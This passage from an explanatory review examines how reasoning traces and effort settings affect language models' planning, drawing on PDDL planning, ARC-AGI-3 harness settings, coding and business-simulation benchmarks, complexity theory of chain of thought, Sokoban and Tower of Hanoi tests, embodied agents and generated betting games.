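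The instruction to "provide only the plan", which every model received, may also have widened the gap. GPT-5 could work through the problem in its trace first, but GPT-4.1 had no separate trace, so it had nowhere to work if it followed the instruction literally. Lei and colleagues found that such instructions can sharply reduce a model's accuracy on open-ended questions. GPT-4.1 might have solved more than 20 tasks with a prompt that encouraged it to track the state after each action. Some of the difference would then come from having room to write rather than from special training to reason.

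Running GPT-5 on the same 360 tasks at several effort levels would help separate these explanations, as would rerunning GPT-4.1 on them and letting it write out its reasoning.

### What the plans cost

The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners, even where they solved as many tasks.

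A language model is therefore a poor choice of planner for a delivery company that already has its problem in PDDL. A classical planner costs less and produces plans that are valid by construction. The company would have to check a language model's plan with VAL and try again if it failed.

The case for using a language model is stronger when nobody has written the problem in PDDL. Most real problems arrive as emails, spreadsheets and half-stated preferences, and an expert has to turn these into a formal task. Corrêa and colleagues suggest combining a language model, which would handle messy descriptions and unfamiliar domains, with a classical planner, which would supply the guarantees. In such a system, a long reasoning trace that searches for the plan would often be wasted, and the reasoning would be more useful for getting the formal description right.

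### Reasoning before every move

In a PDDL task, the model gets all the rules at the start and has to produce one complete plan. An agent usually has to act before it knows all the rules, then change its plan based on what happens.

Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Reason to Play*, tested this with simple video games on a grid. The model saw a text description of coloured objects and their positions, but was not told which object was the player, a key or an enemy. In one game, Bait, the player has to push boxes into deadly holes, collect a key and reach a door. Each game had nine levels, later levels added new rules, and the model had to win a level twice in a row to advance.

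The researchers ran eight open-weight models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families in two conditions. In the first, the model reasoned before each move, and the software copied that reasoning into the conversation so the model could read it on later turns. In the second, reasoning was off, and the model could reply only with its chosen action. Both conditions kept the full history of observations and moves.

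DeepSeek V3.2 solved 65% of levels with reasoning and 18% without it. The largest Qwen model solved 55% with reasoning and 19% without it. People playing the same games solved 75%, but they had a time limit instead of a step limit.

These comparisons use the same model in each condition. They are unusually well controlled because a single-move answer, such as "up", has no room for reasoning within it.

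The fall was not quite uniform across models, although Botos and colleagues describe it that way. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 11% of levels with reasoning, while every model solved at least 13% without it, so reasoning gave the weakest model no advantage. The strongest model solved more than three times as many levels with reasoning as without it. A small model may reason too poorly for its reasoning traces to help.

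In one excerpt, DeepSeek V3.2 used its first reasoning trace in a game based on *Zelda* mostly to work out which object it controlled. The trace ran to more than 12,000 characters. The model tried moving up, saw the dark blue object move up, and concluded that this was the player. It then compared distances to the other objects and chose to visit the nearer one first. Later traces were only a few sentences long because the model could read its earlier conclusions.

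Even with reasoning, the models were less efficient than people after their first win on a level. People's next win took a median of 32 steps, while the models' took between 45 and 88. Some Qwen models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one in their traces. Larger Qwen models did this less often, and DeepSeek's models almost never did.

### Remembering earlier reasoning

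Turning reasoning off in *Reason to Play* prevented the model from reasoning about its current move and also left it no earlier reasoning to read. The study's appendix describes the condition as removing reasoning traces from the conversation, but the results can't show how much of the loss came from the missing traces alone. Measuring that would require a third condition, in which the model reasons before every move and the software then deletes the trace.

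OpenAI ran a similar test on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, scores models by how few actions they need compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness, the software that connected the model to the games, deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

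OpenAI then kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and switched on compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output tokens fell to about a sixth. The model reasoned in both runs, so this gain came from retaining more of the earlier context. OpenAI reports one score for both changes, so the contribution of each is unknown.

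| Test | Reasons before the current move? | Can read its earlier reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Botos and colleagues, reasoning on | Yes | Yes |
| Botos and colleagues, reasoning off | No | No |
| OpenAI, official harness | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, with both settings on | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the change used general-purpose settings that are open to all of its API customers. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted those settings and objected only to harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

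ARC Prize has since published results for both kinds of harness in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers six effort levels for a model released in September 2026. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" keeps the model's hidden reasoning state and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Cost | Score, provider adapter | Cost |
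|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum increased the score by 45 points with the standard harness, but by less than one point with the adapter. An evaluator's conclusion about how much reasoning effort matters in these games would therefore depend on which harness they used. Scores with the adapter were close to 100%, which left little room for improvement, so reasoning effort might still help more on harder games.

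Oddly, Astra did twice as well with effort set to "none" as with low effort on the standard harness. With no private trace, it may have put more of its reasoning into its visible notes, which the harness kept. At low effort, that reasoning may have been in the private trace and then lost. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes contained plans in a compressed shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Comparing the notes from the two settings would test this explanation.

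The "none" row also complicates OpenAI's account of why its settings helped. With effort at "none", Astra should have had little or no hidden reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better access to the game's history probably explains much of that gain. Astra's result contrasts with the poor scores that Botos and colleagues found with reasoning off, but Astra is a much stronger model, the games are different, and it may have had room to write more than a bare move.

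The total bill for the adapter runs also fell with each increase in reasoning effort, from $23,457 at "none" to $17,332 at maximum. Reasoning costs money, but a model that thinks longer before each move may need fewer moves, and each move it avoids saves another pass through the conversation. For agents, the cost of a reasoning setting therefore depends on the whole task, not just the length of one reply.

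The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that in a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, only Astra had the adapter. Astra's best score on the standard harness was 62.7%.

ARC-AGI-3 will be less useful for studying the strongest models. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

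In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra also did some of its planning outside its reasoning, by writing small programs for each game, including search algorithms and planners. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting patrols. This is close to the combination that Corrêa and colleagues recommend, except that the language model also wrote the planner. ARC Prize treats results from this setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

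### When more effort stops helping

Results from longer and more realistic tasks are less consistent. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, gives an agent a software repository and a description of one issue, and the agent must produce a finished change. It has to find the relevant code, decide what to alter and avoid breaking anything else. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, a solution passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would reject a change for failing. The 50 hardest of the 150 tasks form a subset called Diamond.

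Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports Diamond pass rates of 30.2% for Fable 5, 14.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.4% for GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, one level below the maximum. It also reports that Fable 5 at medium effort beat every other model at any effort. On these tasks, choosing the better model raised the pass rate more than increasing a weaker model's effort.

According to the developer site SitePoint, a later model, Claude Opus 5, did best at medium effort on an updated version of the benchmark, scoring 53.4% on the 100 hardest tasks. This report is second-hand and needs confirming, but it could be right. Anthropic's effort setting affects everything the agent does, and an agent that does more may change more code, which creates more chances to break a rule.

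Published rankings can hide this pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* charts each model at the effort level that gave its best score. This is a fair way to compare what models can achieve, but a customer who assumes the best score came from the highest setting could pay more for worse results.

Vending-Bench 2 has a clearer case of high effort beating maximum effort. The model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email, managing stock and setting prices. Its score is the money in the bank at the end. Anthropic ran Fable 5 at every effort level, and the model did best at high effort, finishing with $5,680.26. The older Opus 4.8 finished with slightly more, $5,787.43. The first version of the system card attributed Fable 5's result to maximum effort, and Anthropic corrected it two days later.

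Anthropic published only the best balance, so the maximum-effort run may have finished a few dollars behind or a few thousand. Choosing the best of several runs also favours lucky ones, and luck can have a large effect over a year of business decisions. The result is therefore weak evidence that maximum effort harms a model's planning, but better evidence against assuming that more effort always helps, because the maximum-effort run did not finish first.

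### Planning measured in human time

We can also describe planning ability by the length of task a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person typically needs for tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured this without any written reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought (CoT). Across 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, tool use and other areas, the strongest models, such as GPT-5.5, had a horizon of about three minutes.

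That horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019, so models are also improving with reasoning off. The benefit of reasoning measured on one model may therefore not hold for its successor, and tasks that needed written reasoning in 2024 may not need it now.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known time horizons. Dividing one of these by Redwood's three minutes would mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of using different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* relies mainly on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR has found that horizons differ between fields.

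## Why does reasoning help with some parts of planning and not others?

Reasoning helps most when a problem breaks into small steps and the model can write down each result and use it in the next step, as when it tracks a truck through a list of deliveries. Reasoning has helped much less when a model has to work out what can never happen, count a long row of identical symbols, or judge an angle in an image.

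### What written steps add

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer can compare many parts of the input at once, but it can build only on results from earlier layers. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the model can do one after another to produce a token, even though it can do many in parallel.

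Suppose a map lists one-way roads in random order, and the model has to say whether a truck can get from the depot to a customer. An obvious method is to mark the depot, then every town one road away, then every town one road from those, and so on. Each round depends on the result of the previous one. Planning has the same structure, with states in place of towns and actions in place of roads, though the full map is usually far too big to write down.

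*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it can write before answering. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at most, and still not one-way route-finding |
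| About *n* | Enough to follow any finite-state machine |
| About *n*² | Enough to decide whether a one-way route exists |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of simple logic gates, however long the input. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as some power of the input's length. A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads its input, like a robot moving between ten rooms as it follows a list of instructions.

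The claim that route-finding needs more than log *n* tokens depends on conjectures that most complexity theorists accept. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

Kolaitis and Sengupta also explain how the written tokens serve as memory. In their proofs, a transformer simulates a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer can't store the tape, so it writes a token for each change. To read a given square, it finds the token it wrote when the computer was last there. A model can track deliveries in a similar way. To find parcel 7, it can look for the most recent line in its trace that moved parcel 7, without storing every parcel's location at once.

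Small experiments fit this account. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested transformers on four arithmetic problems. The transformers could express the correct function for the three inherently serial problems only with written steps. But the steps don't have to be in words. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a small network repeated its internal computation several times before answering questions about routes. It could handle a route with *N* links once it had *N* repetitions, but with one fewer it did no better than guessing.

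### How much reasoning a problem needs

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer needs a longer reasoning trace to tell reliably whether a route exists on a map with more roads, and that the length must grow at least in proportion to the number of roads. The proof assumes that the model can use only a limited amount of information from earlier text when it produces each token. If the trace is too short, one can construct two maps that look identical to the model at every step of its reasoning, although a route exists on only one. The model gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about one.

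The limit depends on the problem. If each town has a single road out, the model can follow the chain, and the number of tokens it needs depends on the length of the chain rather than the size of the map. Tomlinson and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on route-finding and two other problems. Its token use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the input, and performance fell substantially when they set the reasoning budget too low.

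*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) includes a related proof for a simplified type of transformer. The study also trained small transformers on maps with 5 to 35 points and no loops, and they answered perfectly at every map size when they had enough room to write out the search.

These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, and training may not find those weights. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't rule out solving a small puzzle in a single run. Consistent with this, Redwood Research found that models can do tasks of about three minutes with no written reasoning. But the theory explains why a bigger planning problem may need a longer trace, and why cutting the trace short can make a model fail abruptly.

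### Two abilities within planning

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested whether reasoning helps with all parts of planning, as it should if planning were a single ability. They used ACPBench Hard, a set of open-ended questions that a planner has to be able to answer. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *ACPBench Hard*, had found that language models, with a few exceptions, scored below 65% on these questions.

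The benchmark has eight kinds of question, with 130 of each, for a total of 1,040. Huang and colleagues ran nine open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Granite 3.3 families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Each model answered under three conditions:

1. Directly, with reasoning off and examples that showed only answers.
2. With reasoning on and examples that included worked steps.
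3. With reasoning on and a scratchpad of four files, in which the model could list states to explore, states already visited, dead ends and points where it had turned back.

The researchers then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The test-takers here were the 27 combinations of model and condition. The version they preferred has two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and two difficulties for each question, *b*₁ and *b*₂:

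P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The first ability, which Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning, is judging individual actions and their effects. The second, structural enumeration, is judging what a series of actions could ever reach. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

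Suppose reasoning raises a model's operational ability from 0 to 2 on a question with *b*₁ = 0. The first term rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If the second term is also 0.88, success rises from 44% to 78%. If the second term is only 0.12, success rises from 6% to 11%. The relative improvement is the same, but in the second case even perfect operational reasoning couldn't raise success above 12%.

Huang and colleagues estimate that turning reasoning on raised operational ability by 4.02 and lowered structural ability by 0.49. Larger models showed the same imbalance. The researchers don't publish accuracy with and without reasoning for each kind of question, so the next table puts their estimates into the formula for a hypothetical model that starts with both abilities at zero, using the average difficulty of each kind of question. The last column gives measured accuracy with reasoning on, which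 they report for six of the eight kinds.

| Question | Direct, calculated | Reasoning, calculated | Reasoning, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every action possible now | 2% | 22% | – |
| Choose a next action towards the goal | 14% | 38% | – |
| Find the first invalid step in a plan | 34% | 81% | 71% |
| State what an action changes | 37% | 72% | 72% |
| Remove unnecessary steps from a plan | 73% | 90% | 93% |
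| Name a fact that every valid plan must make true | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| Judge which facts can ever become true | 37% | 31% | 42% |
| Judge which actions can ever become possible | 0.4% | 0.5% | 8% |

The small losses are calculated from the −0.49 estimate and aren't good evidence that reasoning does harm. Their contrast with the 35- to 47-point gains in checking a plan and tracking an action's effects is much more informative.

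### Why reachability is harder

A model can work out what an action changes from just the current state and the rule for that action, but to show that an action can never become possible, it has to rule it out in every state the problem could reach. In one delivery problem, Huang and colleagues counted more than 200,000 states within eight steps of the start, too many to list one by one in the 16,384 tokens their models had for reasoning.

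A model can often find a general rule instead of working through a list. In one example, the model had to name an action that could never become possible. One correct answer was to unload an aeroplane at a place with no airport. The model instead chose a flight between two airports, which was possible immediately. It had misidentified the airports, and it never followed up a reminder in its notes to check for other airports. Using more tokens wouldn't necessarily have fixed this mistake.

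Providing the missing information helped with some questions. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the facts that could become true, its accuracy at judging such facts rose from 55.4% to 70.0%. A partial list reduced it to 36.9%, perhaps because the model assumed that facts missing from the list were impossible. A complete list also raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy on these questions by about 15 points. But Gemma's accuracy at judging which actions could become possible barely rose, from 7.7% to 8.5%, so making the list is only part of the difficulty.

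The models also did badly when they had to write a program to do the search. Gemma-4-12B scored 16.9% on reachable facts this way, compared with 46.9% using ordinary reasoning. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded in writing its own search programs for ARC-AGI-3, so much stronger models may not have the same bottleneck.

Checking a suggested answer was far easier than finding one. When Huang and colleagues turned the question about possible actions into a yes/no question, accuracy rose from 8% to 76%. Guessing would score about 50% on a yes/no question, so the rise overstates the difference, but a test made up of such questions would still make a model look much better at planning.

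### How strong is the evidence for two abilities?

The direct condition may have been unfairly hard because it used a heavier penalty for repeated tokens (1.40, compared with 1.05 when reasoning was on). A list of possible actions repeats the same brackets and object names many times, so some of the gain on questions that require such a list may come from the lighter penalty.

The statistical evidence for two abilities also depends partly on how the sample is counted. Huang and colleagues chose two abilities partly because that version had the lowest BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters more heavily as the sample grows. Their published figures match a sample size of nine, the number of AI models. With a sample size of 27, the number of combinations of model and condition, BIC would favour a single ability. AIC, a similar score that doesn't depend on sample size, favours two.

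Better evidence comes from predicting answers that were left out of the fitting. The version with two abilities predicted 86.1% of them correctly, compared with 84.7% for one ability and 86.3% for four. The advantage of two abilities over one is modest, and the way the benchmark's designers divided up the questions may have contributed to it. The difference between checking actions and judging reachability seems real for these models, but the data don't establish that planning consists of exactly two abilities.

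The scratchpad didn't fix the weakness either. On a shared subset of questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 46.8% when answering directly, 63.0% with reasoning and 48.8% with the scratchpad. A more capable agent harness raised the scratchpad score to 56.3%, still below the score with ordinary reasoning. With that harness, the model correctly answered 95.2% of the structurally easiest quarter of questions and 7.5% of the hardest quarter.

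### Losing count in a corridor

A model can also fail at planning because of a much simpler weakness. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B on the easiest possible version of Sokoban. Each map was a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a box in between. The player only had to keep moving towards the goal, pushing the box.

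Corridors ranged from 5 to 100 squares. The models had to write out every move and got credit only for exactly the right sequence. Performance declined consistently once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and in the longest corridors the models failed almost completely.

Monti and colleagues attribute this mainly to miscounting, which becomes more likely as the corridor gets longer, just as small errors add up in a long PDDL plan. With a 2% chance of miscounting at each square, a model would succeed 60% of the time at 25 squares, 36% at 50 and 13% at 100. This matches the general decline, but not the plateau that the models showed on short corridors or GPT-5-mini's unusually good results at around 50 squares. Monti and colleagues suspect that memorisation explains the GPT-5-mini results, but couldn't check.

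In a second experiment, GPT-5-mini described the corridor in PDDL and a classical planner then found the moves, but the results improved only modestly. The model made only 7 syntax errors in 320 attempts, but many of its descriptions were valid PDDL for a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner correctly solved the wrong problem. This is an important weakness in the division of labour that Corrêa and colleagues recommend, because a planner can guarantee only that a plan fits the description it receives.

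The 25-move limit isn't a general limit on planning, since GPT-5 produced far longer valid plans in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, where the PDDL file gave the objects names. SokoBench draws a corridor as a row of identical characters that the model has to count, so it may mostly measure counting. Monti and colleagues didn't test the models with reasoning off, so we can't tell from their results how much reasoning helped.

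### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A 2025 dispute about another puzzle raised the same question of whether failing to write out a long plan means failing to plan. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues argued that reasoning models' accuracy collapses when puzzles become complex enough. They found that the models unexpectedly reasoned less beyond a certain level of difficulty.

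One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player has to move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the *n* − 1 back on top of it. If M(*n*) is the smallest number of moves:

M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1

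Critics replied that the models failed because the answers were too long for their output limits. The table illustrates this, assuming 10 tokens per move. The last column gives the chance of a perfect answer from a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
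| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 14 | 16,383 | 163,830 | Almost zero |

An answer for 12 disks would exceed the 32,768-token limit used in SokoBench, even with no reasoning before it. The critics are therefore right about tall towers, but their point can't explain a failure with 8 disks, where the answer uses less than a tenth of the limit.

Accumulated mistakes could also explain the sudden collapse, as the last column shows. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that makes one mistake per thousand moves goes from usually succeeding to almost always failing within four disks. This can happen even if the model still knows the method, but failing to carry it out reliably is a real weakness if someone needs the full list of moves.

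Asking for a short program that prints the moves avoids the length problem, but it tests whether a model knows the method rather than whether it can follow it step by step for a thousand moves. The puzzle also requires little search because the same pattern works at every size. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) similarly points out that long plans for carrying balls between rooms repeat a simple pattern, while short Blocksworld plans can be harder because achieving one part of the goal can undo another.

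Later results are evidence against a general collapse at these plan lengths. GPT-5 solved a different puzzle with a 1,729-step plan, which is longer than the solution for 10 disks. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems without a separate planner. One set contained disguised Blocksworld problems, a type on which o1-preview had scored 52.8% in 2024.

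On SokoBench, models kept using more tokens as the corridors got longer, even though models in the earlier finding reasoned less on harder problems. Monti and colleagues saw the same broad pattern in performance, which went from good to declining to hopeless. In the long corridors, the models often repeated the same move or line of reasoning until they reached the token limit, so they also failed to use extra reasoning well, though not by giving up early.

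### When reasoning makes things worse

Reasoning can improve a plan but make its execution worse. Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, tested models that controlled an agent in simulated rooms. The model saw the agent's view and chose movements such as "rotate right 15 degrees" or "move ahead 0.5 metres". Separate tests measured four skills: describing the scene, planning a household task, walking to a visible object, and turning to centre an object in view.

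Peng and colleagues turned on reasoning before each action for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Both models got better at describing scenes and planning, but worse at walking to objects and centring them. In the planning test, the agent could call ready-made navigation functions, so the model mostly had to decide what to do and in what order. The movement tests required it to estimate distances and angles from an image.

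The researchers suggest that too much reasoning interferes with simple actions, but they didn't test why. Alternatively, written reasoning may add little to a visual estimate. A model that misjudges an angle as 30 degrees can reason carefully from that number and still turn too far. The comparison may also have been imperfect for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because developers can't fully turn off its reasoning.

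Reasoning models can do well at precise movement. OpenAI's o3 centred the object in 64.2% of attempts, the best result of the 15 models tested, while the non-reasoning GPT-4o did so in 7.5%. These are different models, so the gap doesn't show what the reasoning trace contributed, but o3's result suggests that training a model to reason doesn't necessarily damage this skill.

Longer reasoning can reduce accuracy on text problems too. Huang and colleagues cite several studies of "overthinking", in which models got worse through loops of self-doubt and accumulating errors. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that each time a model rechecks its answer, it has a 20% chance of fixing a wrong answer and a 10% chance of spoiling a right one. If *a* is its accuracy before a recheck, its accuracy afterwards is:

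*a*′ = 0.9*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*)

Five rechecks raise the model's accuracy from 30% to about 61% on hard problems but lower it from 90% to about 71% on easy ones. In both cases, accuracy moves towards 67%, where the model fixes as many answers as it spoils. Real models probably spoil fewer answers on easy problems, but the example shows how rechecking can help on some tasks and hurt on others.

The small network in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* has a built-in gate that favours keeping the answer once the network has found it, so extra steps rarely do harm. An ordinary reasoning trace has no such gate, and a model can write down the right plan, reconsider it and replace it with a worse one.

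## Does reasoning make models better at competitive games?

Reasoning probably makes models better at competitive games, but changing one model's reasoning setting has had much smaller measured effects than replacing a non-reasoning model with a reasoning one. In chess against a random opponent, reasoning models won 45% of their games and non-reasoning models won less than 1%. In a large set of card games, four models won between 0.06 and 0.53 more chips per game at high effort than at low effort, and only one of the gains was statistically significant.

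### What hidden cards add

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. In chess, both players see the whole board, so they can choose moves by looking ahead through the possible replies. Poker players also have to plan ahead, but they can't see each other's cards, so they have to infer what an opponent might hold from how that opponent bets and act without knowing whether they're right. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), poker also requires models to adapt to their opponents' playing styles.

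A three-card game shows what this involves. Bob holds the queen, and Alice is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. The pot contains 2 chips. Alice can bet 1 more, and Bob can then call or fold. If Alice bets only with the king, Bob will always fold and her bet earns nothing extra. If she also bets every time she has the jack, Bob should always call. Let *q* be the chance that a bet is a bluff. Bob gains 3 chips by calling a bluff and loses 1 by calling a king, so he has no reason to prefer either choice when:

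3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 0, so *q* = 1/4

Alice achieves this by always betting with the king and betting with the jack one time in three. This is part of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Alice should therefore play the jack unpredictably, which is an unusual requirement for a reasoning trace that works towards a single best answer.

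### Fifty new card games

Models' training data includes a lot about poker, so good results at poker may partly reflect memory. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with a program that generates new two-player betting games. It varies the deck, the private cards and the order of betting, and can add auctions, card swaps or chances to peek at an opponent's hand. The program tried 12,351 games and kept 2,000 that were playable and reasonably fair. The researchers then chose 50 that differed widely.

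Twelve models played 40,412 matches, each consisting of a single deal. The models had no memory of earlier deals and didn't know who their opponent was. Each pair of models played every deal twice with the seats swapped, so that neither benefited from better cards. The researchers estimated each model's strength α from the chip margin *y* between models *i* and *j*:

*y* = α*ᵢ* − α*ⱼ* + error, with the strengths adding up to zero

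The margin is one player's gain minus the other's, so winning 3 chips counts as 6. GPT-6 Astra came first with a strength of +0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B came last with −2.56, a gap of about 3.3 chips per game. Llama was far behind the other eleven models, which were within about 1.3 chips of each other. On the eight hardest games, the gap between best and worst widened to 5.6 chips, partly because those games had larger stakes.

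### Low effort against high effort

Shadarevian and colleagues also tested low- and high-effort versions of four models on identical deals against the same opponents. This produced 260 pairs of results in which only the effort setting differed.

| Model | Extra chips per game at high effort | 95% interval | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.53 | +0.40 to +0.60 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.37 | −0.31 to +1.21 | 104 |
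| GPT-5.4 | +0.19 | 0.00 to +0.36 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.06 | −1.83 to +2.00 | 32 |

If effort made no difference, all four results would be positive about one time in sixteen, so the pattern is suggestive, but the individual results are weak. The only significant gain, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, comes from three games. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling whole games, so this one may show little more than how much those three games differed. If the true gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 0.37 chips, the researchers would need three or four times as much data to rule out zero.

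The largest gain from more reasoning effort, 0.53 chips, is about a sixth of the gap between the best and worst models. Llama's poor results widen that gap, which makes effort look less important than it is. Without Llama, the same gain is about two-fifths of the gap. GPT-5.4's smaller gain of 0.19 chips equals the difference between fifth and second place on the leaderboard.

The test also compares low effort with high effort and has no condition with reasoning turned off. A model at low effort still reasons, and the first few hundred tokens of reasoning may provide most of the benefit. The researchers could have tested two of the four models without reasoning, since developers can turn it off on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

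### Little room for improvement

These games may also be too short and too easy for strong models to gain much from extra reasoning. A model typically made only two or three decisions per match, and the best models rarely got them wrong.

The researchers computed equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games, and ten models then played against them from both seats. The five frontier models essentially broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88. Breaking even is the best result a player can expect against an equilibrium strategy when each side plays both seats.

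The researchers also measured regret, which is how many chips an action loses compared with the best action, assuming equilibrium play afterwards. Frontier models chose zero-regret actions 98% of the time in the easiest third of games and 93% in the hardest third, although most of the hardest games were too large to score. GPT-6 Astra chose zero-regret actions 99.1% of the time overall.

A model that breaks even may not be playing the equilibrium, because it may always choose the same action where the equilibrium requires a random mixture. When the researchers repeated the same prompt ten times for each of these decisions, Astra changed its answer on only 9% of them. An opponent who knew this could have won only about 0.02 extra chips per deal, but Astra could lose more to someone who plays it many times.

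Some evidence suggests that reasoning makes models more predictable. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B and fine-tuned versions with reasoning on and off, on ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants. Reasoning reduced the variety of moves in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three the model almost always made the same move even without reasoning. Accuracy improved substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Predictability does no harm in a game where both players see everything, but a poker player who always bluffs with the same hands is easier to beat.

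### Planning ahead and reading the opponent

To find out which kinds of reasoning were associated with winning, Shadarevian and colleagues had an AI judge score the visible reasoning behind 9,778 moves. The judge gave each move 0 to 3 points for planning ahead, using private information and modelling the opponent.

In the one-third of games where the best action depended most on later events, each extra point for planning was associated with 0.93 more chips than in other games. In the one-third of games where private information was most valuable, each extra point for using it was associated with 1.15 more chips. Reasoning about the opponent showed no clear benefit, even in games that should reward it.

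These are associations, and a model may write more about its hand when the hand decides the result. Neither positive result was significant when the researchers classified the games with an earlier set of measures. The results offer a plausible account of what useful reasoning looks like, but they don't show that a model would win more chips if it were asked to plan more.

Reasoning about the opponent may have failed to help because the models had so little information about it. One of the 50 games resembles the three-card example, with different stakes, and its equilibrium requires a player to bluff with the jack 9 times in 13. GPT-5.4 and Astra both worked this out correctly in their traces. Astra then bluffed against Llama and lost six chips per bluff, because Llama called every time with the queen. GPT-5.4 folded the queen, which was right because almost no other model bluffed. Success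 depended on guessing how the opponent would play, which the models couldn't work out from the equilibrium.

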